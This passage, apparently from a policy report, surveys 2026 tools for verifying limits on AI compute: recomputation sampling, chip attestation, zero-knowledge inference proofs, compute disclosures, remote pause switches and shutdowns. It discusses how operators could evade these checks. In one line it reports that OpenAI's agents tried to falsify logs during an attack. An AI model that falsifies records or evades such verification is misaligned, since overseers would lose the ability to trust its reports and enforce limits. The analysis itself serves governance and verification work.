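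The charge fits some proposals better than others. Chip controls and costly testing requirements protect companies that are already ahead. A common ceiling restrains the leader first, and followers can keep catching up until they reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their advantage, though they would also be safe from being overtaken. A company interested only in publicity would probably avoid the burdens of hosting embedded evaluators and disclosing internal test scores.

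The companies' motives matter for deciding who should set a limit, but they are not evidence of whether it would work, since self-interest and real fear can lead to the same proposal. If the leading developers choose how the limit is measured, where it is first set and the conditions for exceeding it, they can set it just above what they already planned to build. China has particular reason to want a say in those choices because it would be asked to accept a limit while it is behind.

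## Verification tools built in 2026, and what they cannot yet show

Any limit on AI needs inspectors who can tell whether computers are being used within it. Most verification designs from 2023–2025 existed only on paper, but in 2026 engineers began to build and test some of the parts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or the machines. Some wanted to repeat parts of a computation, some to have the chip sign a report of what it is running, and others to have the operator supply a mathematical proof. These methods apply only to data centres that inspectors already know about, so they don't help to find undeclared ones.

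### Doing the work again

The simplest check is to redo randomly chosen pieces of an operator's recorded work and see whether the results match. Shavit proposed this for training runs in 2023. In June 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design published algorithms for checking inference and training. It is probably better to begin with inference, and to audit finished models until checks on training are ready.

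Shavit's scheme needed a small cluster of chips that both governments trusted, and it is hard to think who could make them. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that rivals could do without such chips. Operators would add equipment to existing data centres to rerun random samples of the computation on site. The data would never leave the building, so the inspected country would have less reason to worry about who made the equipment.

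Machines can return slightly different results even when no one is cheating, so Shavit allowed a margin of error, which a cheater could try to exploit. Checks on inference may not need this margin, because a model gives the same output, bit for bit, if the checker uses the same hardware and software, divides the work in the same way, and knows how many requests the original machine was handling at once. The operator would have to log that one extra number for each pass through the model.

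How many samples inspectors need depends on how much of the record is false. If a fraction f of the recorded work is misdescribed, n random samples include at least one false piece with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A site with 29,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days using only 290 of them, or 1% of the site. If the operator disguised that run as work for customers, inspectors who reran 300 random samples of the site's recorded work would have a 95% chance of including a piece of it. But an operator that left those 290 chips out of its records would pass every rerun, so inspectors also have to count the chips and check that those listed as idle are not in use.

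Honest operators will sometimes fail the test too. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the draft, Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation, and recalls the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons. The two governments would need to learn beforehand which errors are normal. They would also have to agree on steps for the operator to reveal progressively more information until both sides know whether a mismatch was an error or deliberate cheating. An operator with a legitimate secret might refuse the last step, and outsiders could not distinguish it from an operator that was cheating.

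### A report signed by the chip

Attestation lets a machine produce a signed report about itself. As Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, the manufacturer builds a unique key into a device and issues a certificate for that key. The device signs the report with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the certificate. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, chips in a data centre can already use attestation to show that they are genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates. Confidential computing adds a sealed area inside the chip, so that the report can also cover the code running there.

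The company Lucid Computing is building verification tools on this basis. Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* describes the process. A user asks for an "AI Passport", Lucid requests a report from the sealed area, and the hardware signs the report, which includes hashes of the code and the model's weights. If the hash of the weights matches that of an approved model, nobody has altered the weights.

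An inspector who accepts an attestation report knows which model and program a particular chip had loaded. Somebody still has to read the program and decide whether it is harmless, and the report doesn't cover other chips. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. It also objects that attestation ties the check to particular chips, which leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

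Two rival governments would have serious trouble agreeing on whose keys to trust. Beijing already distrusts Nvidia's chips, and Washington would hardly accept a report signed with a Huawei key. Confidential computing is also not designed to stop the owner of the building that houses the chips. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's own paper on confidential computing for the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". A cloud customer can usually accept that risk, but a treaty would have to rely on chips that a suspected state had kept in its own buildings for months.

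Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes that Lucid build a verification system and a government-funded institute try to defeat it. The institute would write the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and the results would be published even if they were bad. One target is to use an H100's power use to estimate how much computing it has done, to within 10%. That would be accurate enough to catch a large secret training run, but at a site with 29,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 2,900, enough to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

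### Proving which model answered

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that needs no trusted chip. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

The provider of a model first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, from which nobody can recover the weights themselves. When the model answers a question, the provider generates a proof, a file showing that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers call such a proof "zero-knowledge" because it shows that the claim is true without revealing anything else about the secret inputs, here the weights.

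Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. A single H100 generated proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The fingerprint took 39 minutes to prepare and could then be used for roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its average rate.

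Even so, generating the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to process the same text. A data centre that proved all its work would need at least 70 chips making proofs for every chip doing the work, so inspectors would have to check a random sample instead. Proving one request in every thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time. Sampling would work only if the operator committed to a record of every request before learning which ones the inspectors wanted.

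A valid proof also has limited coverage. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although checking every token in a reply was no slower. The person checking also needs to get the fingerprint from somebody other than the provider, who could otherwise supply the fingerprint of a cheaper model. FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than most real conversations contain.

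FlashProve covers a version of the model that works in whole numbers, whereas commercial models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. On two sets of test text, the two versions' top-ranked tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each token had a 7% chance of differing, fewer than one 100-token reply in a thousand would match in full. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every position. A mismatch is therefore no evidence of cheating unless the company has agreed to serve the whole-number version. FlashProve has a more tolerant setting, but a reply that passes it could have come from another source.

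Two other systems that appeared the same month make different compromises. Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai, who supplies those two mismatch rates, reports in *Sable* (2026) that his prover covers a complete reply, including the random selection among likely words, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal the model's weights.

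Song, an independent researcher, wants to check models exactly as companies run them, by proving a random sample of the steps behind each reply. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work about 6.6-fold. So many samples are needed partly because the system is for public use, and a dishonest provider could keep trying in private until it got a sample that missed the skipped steps. The design assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. Inspectors could use far fewer samples if they drew them themselves after the provider had committed to its records. The main test so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

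The bigger gap for verifying a halt is that these systems produce proofs only for inference, not training. A chip that answered a question with an approved model could also have trained a forbidden one later that day. Researchers have sketched similar proofs for training, but the first designs don't cover models that use only part of their network at a time, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

FlashProve suits red lines better because evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. This applies whether they tested if the model would help with weapons or measured the perplexity that Pachocki wants to cap. A regulator could require companies to serve only approved models and ask them for proof.

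### Accounts of what the chips did

Evidence about one chip or one answer is most useful as part of an account of everything a company's chips did. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies should publish such accounts regularly and have outside auditors check them. He works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop and wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible.

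Lifland says that almost any rule short of switching off the chips depends on these disclosures, including rules that don't mention computing power. Suppose a company has to wait three months before using a new model in its own research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal machine was running it, and that staff weren't getting the same help from the version sold to the public or from another company's model. The company could break nearly any such rule on chips that the auditors couldn't see, so auditors have to establish both that the visible chips did what the company claims and that the company has no others.

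Lifland would use the disclosures to cap the share of computing power that goes into AI research, for example at 10%. He argues that delaying only the big training runs would let better methods accumulate unused. Stein-Perlman raised much the same objection to capping finished models. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explained how the accounting would work:

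1. The company logs every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research it adds the code and data. For inference it adds the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes into training.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much capacity was idle.
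3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their example of a company that isn't pacing looks like this:

| Use of computing power | Share | What an auditor would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | Whether it is really larger |
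| Serving customers | 19% | Whether any "customer" is doing the company's own research |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | Whether the company has declared all of it |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | Whether they do anything else |
| Other research and development | 4% | Whether it also makes models more capable |
| Idle | 7% | Whether the chips are really idle |

In their version of the same company with pacing, capabilities work falls from 66% (the first and third rows) to 20%, and serving customers grows to 51%. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them, which makes pacing easier to argue for than a shutdown.

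The 30 project descriptions let outsiders make a modest check. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power in that category, there would be about a 96% chance that the 30 included at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later into financial reports, where a false statement carries liability. They expect a chief executive who might be liable would want to be sure of the figures. Liability wouldn't stop an executive determined to lie, or a group of employees acting behind the executive's back. The logs might also be wrong. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify logs during the Hugging Face attack, and a company's own agents will be among the main users of the chips it is trying to account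 for.

### Inference that is also research

The accounts depend on telling one kind of work from another. Training and inference use chips in different ways, so inspectors could look for the difference, but inference can also contribute to dangerous development. A company runs existing models to write the code for new ones and to generate the data it trains them on. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a task, which is inference, before training can reward it for succeeding. A data centre that did only inference could therefore be doing most of a laboratory's research.

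Dean and Larsen classify inference by its purpose, which an auditor can't see in the computation. Conversation logs would help, but some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of what they wrote. For those customers, the company would log only the amount of text, so an auditor couldn't tell a bank from a subsidiary doing the company's research.

Safety research is just as hard to separate from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Otherwise, a company could avoid the cap by relabelling its projects. But this definition also puts much useful safety work under the cap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it a better product. A strict cap could then limit the research that the extra time was meant for. Dean and Larsen admit that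 they can't define the boundary precisely. They think this doesn't matter much as long as nobody can use the exempt computing power to improve capabilities a great deal, but ensuring that also requires judging which work improves capabilities.

They also concede that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong motive to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure, but nobody has yet run such a system.

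If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, it may be good enough for pacing. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported but still far below 66%. For a halt, 6% is too much. A company with a million H100s would have 60,000 unaccounted for, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about seven weeks.

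### Chips that a rival can stop

Building the limit into the hardware would reduce the reliance on accounting. A working paper from October 2026 proposes a "hardwired pause" on chips capable of training. An H100 can do both training and inference, so a pause on every chip that can train would also stop many chips now serving customers. To keep serving those customers, the industry would need inference-only chips, which Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 were one to four years away.

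Inference-only chips would make it hard to train a new model, because they couldn't adjust its weights, but they wouldn't stop the research described above. Laboratories could keep using existing models to write code, design experiments and prepare data, so they might have a lot ready when the pause ended. Lifland's objection to delaying only the training runs applies here too.

Plan A, in *AI 2040*, would let either the United States or China stop the chips on its own. This avoids a weakness in MIRI's draft treaty, under which each country can veto an inspection of its own territory. A government that suspected cheating could stop the chips without first having to convince its rival or a council, which also eases the problem of detecting a violation in time.

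However, a false alarm would also stop the chips. Suppose two governments each had a 5% chance each year of stopping the chips by mistake. The chance of at least one needless stop would be nearly 10% in the first year and 64% over ten years. Each needless stop would shut down AI services used by hospitals and banks, along with the laboratories. A government could also threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. If a needless stop did a lot of damage, leaders might hesitate to use the switch even when they had good reason to.

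Each government would have to believe that the switch worked on the other's chips and couldn't do anything else to its own. After its dispute with Nvidia over a suspected "kill switch", Beijing would probably want to take part in the design. Chips that stop when they receive a signal would keep running if someone blocked it. Chips that run only while both governments keep renewing their permission are safer in that respect, but a broken connection would stop them too. With either design, older chips without the switch would go on running until inspectors found them or they wore out.

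### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

All these methods require a government to reveal information to a rival. The August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that this creates a vicious circle. Each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, but limiting the exposure leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more assurance. Better AI makes this problem worse, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer other things from the same records.

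The essay's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The inspectors could learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

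Cryptographers point out that a proof can establish a claim without revealing the information behind it. FlashProve does this for a model's weights. An inspector can confirm that an approved model gave an answer, and can get more assurance by asking for proof of every token instead of just one, without learning anything about the weights. This protection depends on the system's design. In Solberg's system, each new proof brings the reader closer to working out the weights.

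But rivals want to know a model's architecture as well as its weights, and FlashProve doesn't hide the architecture. Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof could also leak information about the weights. Song adds that if hidden numbers inside the model sometimes make a proof impossible, an observer who sees enough failures learns something about those numbers. Some of these leaks would be easier to prevent under a treaty than in a commercial service. A customer wants the proof at once, but an inspector could accept a week's proofs every Monday, which would hide how long each one took.

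Verification can reveal patterns in a laboratory's work even when a proof conceals its code. According to the essay, even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power records and job advertisements, or keep them until it had a better AI system to analyse them. A company that publishes the share of its chips used for capabilities research also shows its rivals how much priority it gives to that work.

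The essay asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state. Proofs therefore address the fear of losing weights and code, which is probably what worries companies most. They do much less to address the fear of revealing how much computing power a country has and how it uses it, which is more likely to worry a defence ministry. Governments may be able to accept revealing this second kind of secret. The nuclear powers told each other where their bases were, and an agreement meant to prevent surprise has to reveal something about each side's preparations.

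### Switching the machines off

Governments that wanted a halt soon, before engineers had finished any of these tools, could shut down declared data centres and let inspectors confirm it. The inspectors would count the machines, disconnect them, meter the power supply, and either stay or come back. With the chips switched off, operators would have no code or schedules to reveal, and inspectors wouldn't need to decide what counts as research or rely on data reported by the chips. Small violations would also be easier to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 100 days needs about 0.3 megawatts, which would be hard to notice at a site that normally uses 30 megawatts but easy to notice at one that should be using almost nothing.

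Switching off the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $1.2 billion a day in lost rental value. This assumes that every chip rents for about $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg's figures imply for the chip he used. The estimate is crude, since chips differ and a customer may value the service at far more than the rent. The electricity saved would offset only about 10 to 12 cents per chip-hour, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

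A complete shutdown would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. At the company in Dean and Larsen's example, it would end the 66% that goes into capabilities, but also the 27% that serves customers, screens for misuse and supports other research. Organisations that use AI to repair their software would lose that tool, while attackers with copies of open models on hidden machines might keep theirs. Safety researchers would have more time but no large models to experiment on.

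A partial shutdown would be cheaper and nearly as easy to check. If the company switched off 73% of its chips, it would have enough left for that 27%. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the rest stayed off, without classifying any jobs. Even if the company cheated with every chip it had left, its capabilities work would fall from 66% of the original total to 27%, a cut of about three fifths. That would slow the work substantially but not halt it, since a company that started with a million H100s would still have 270,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days.
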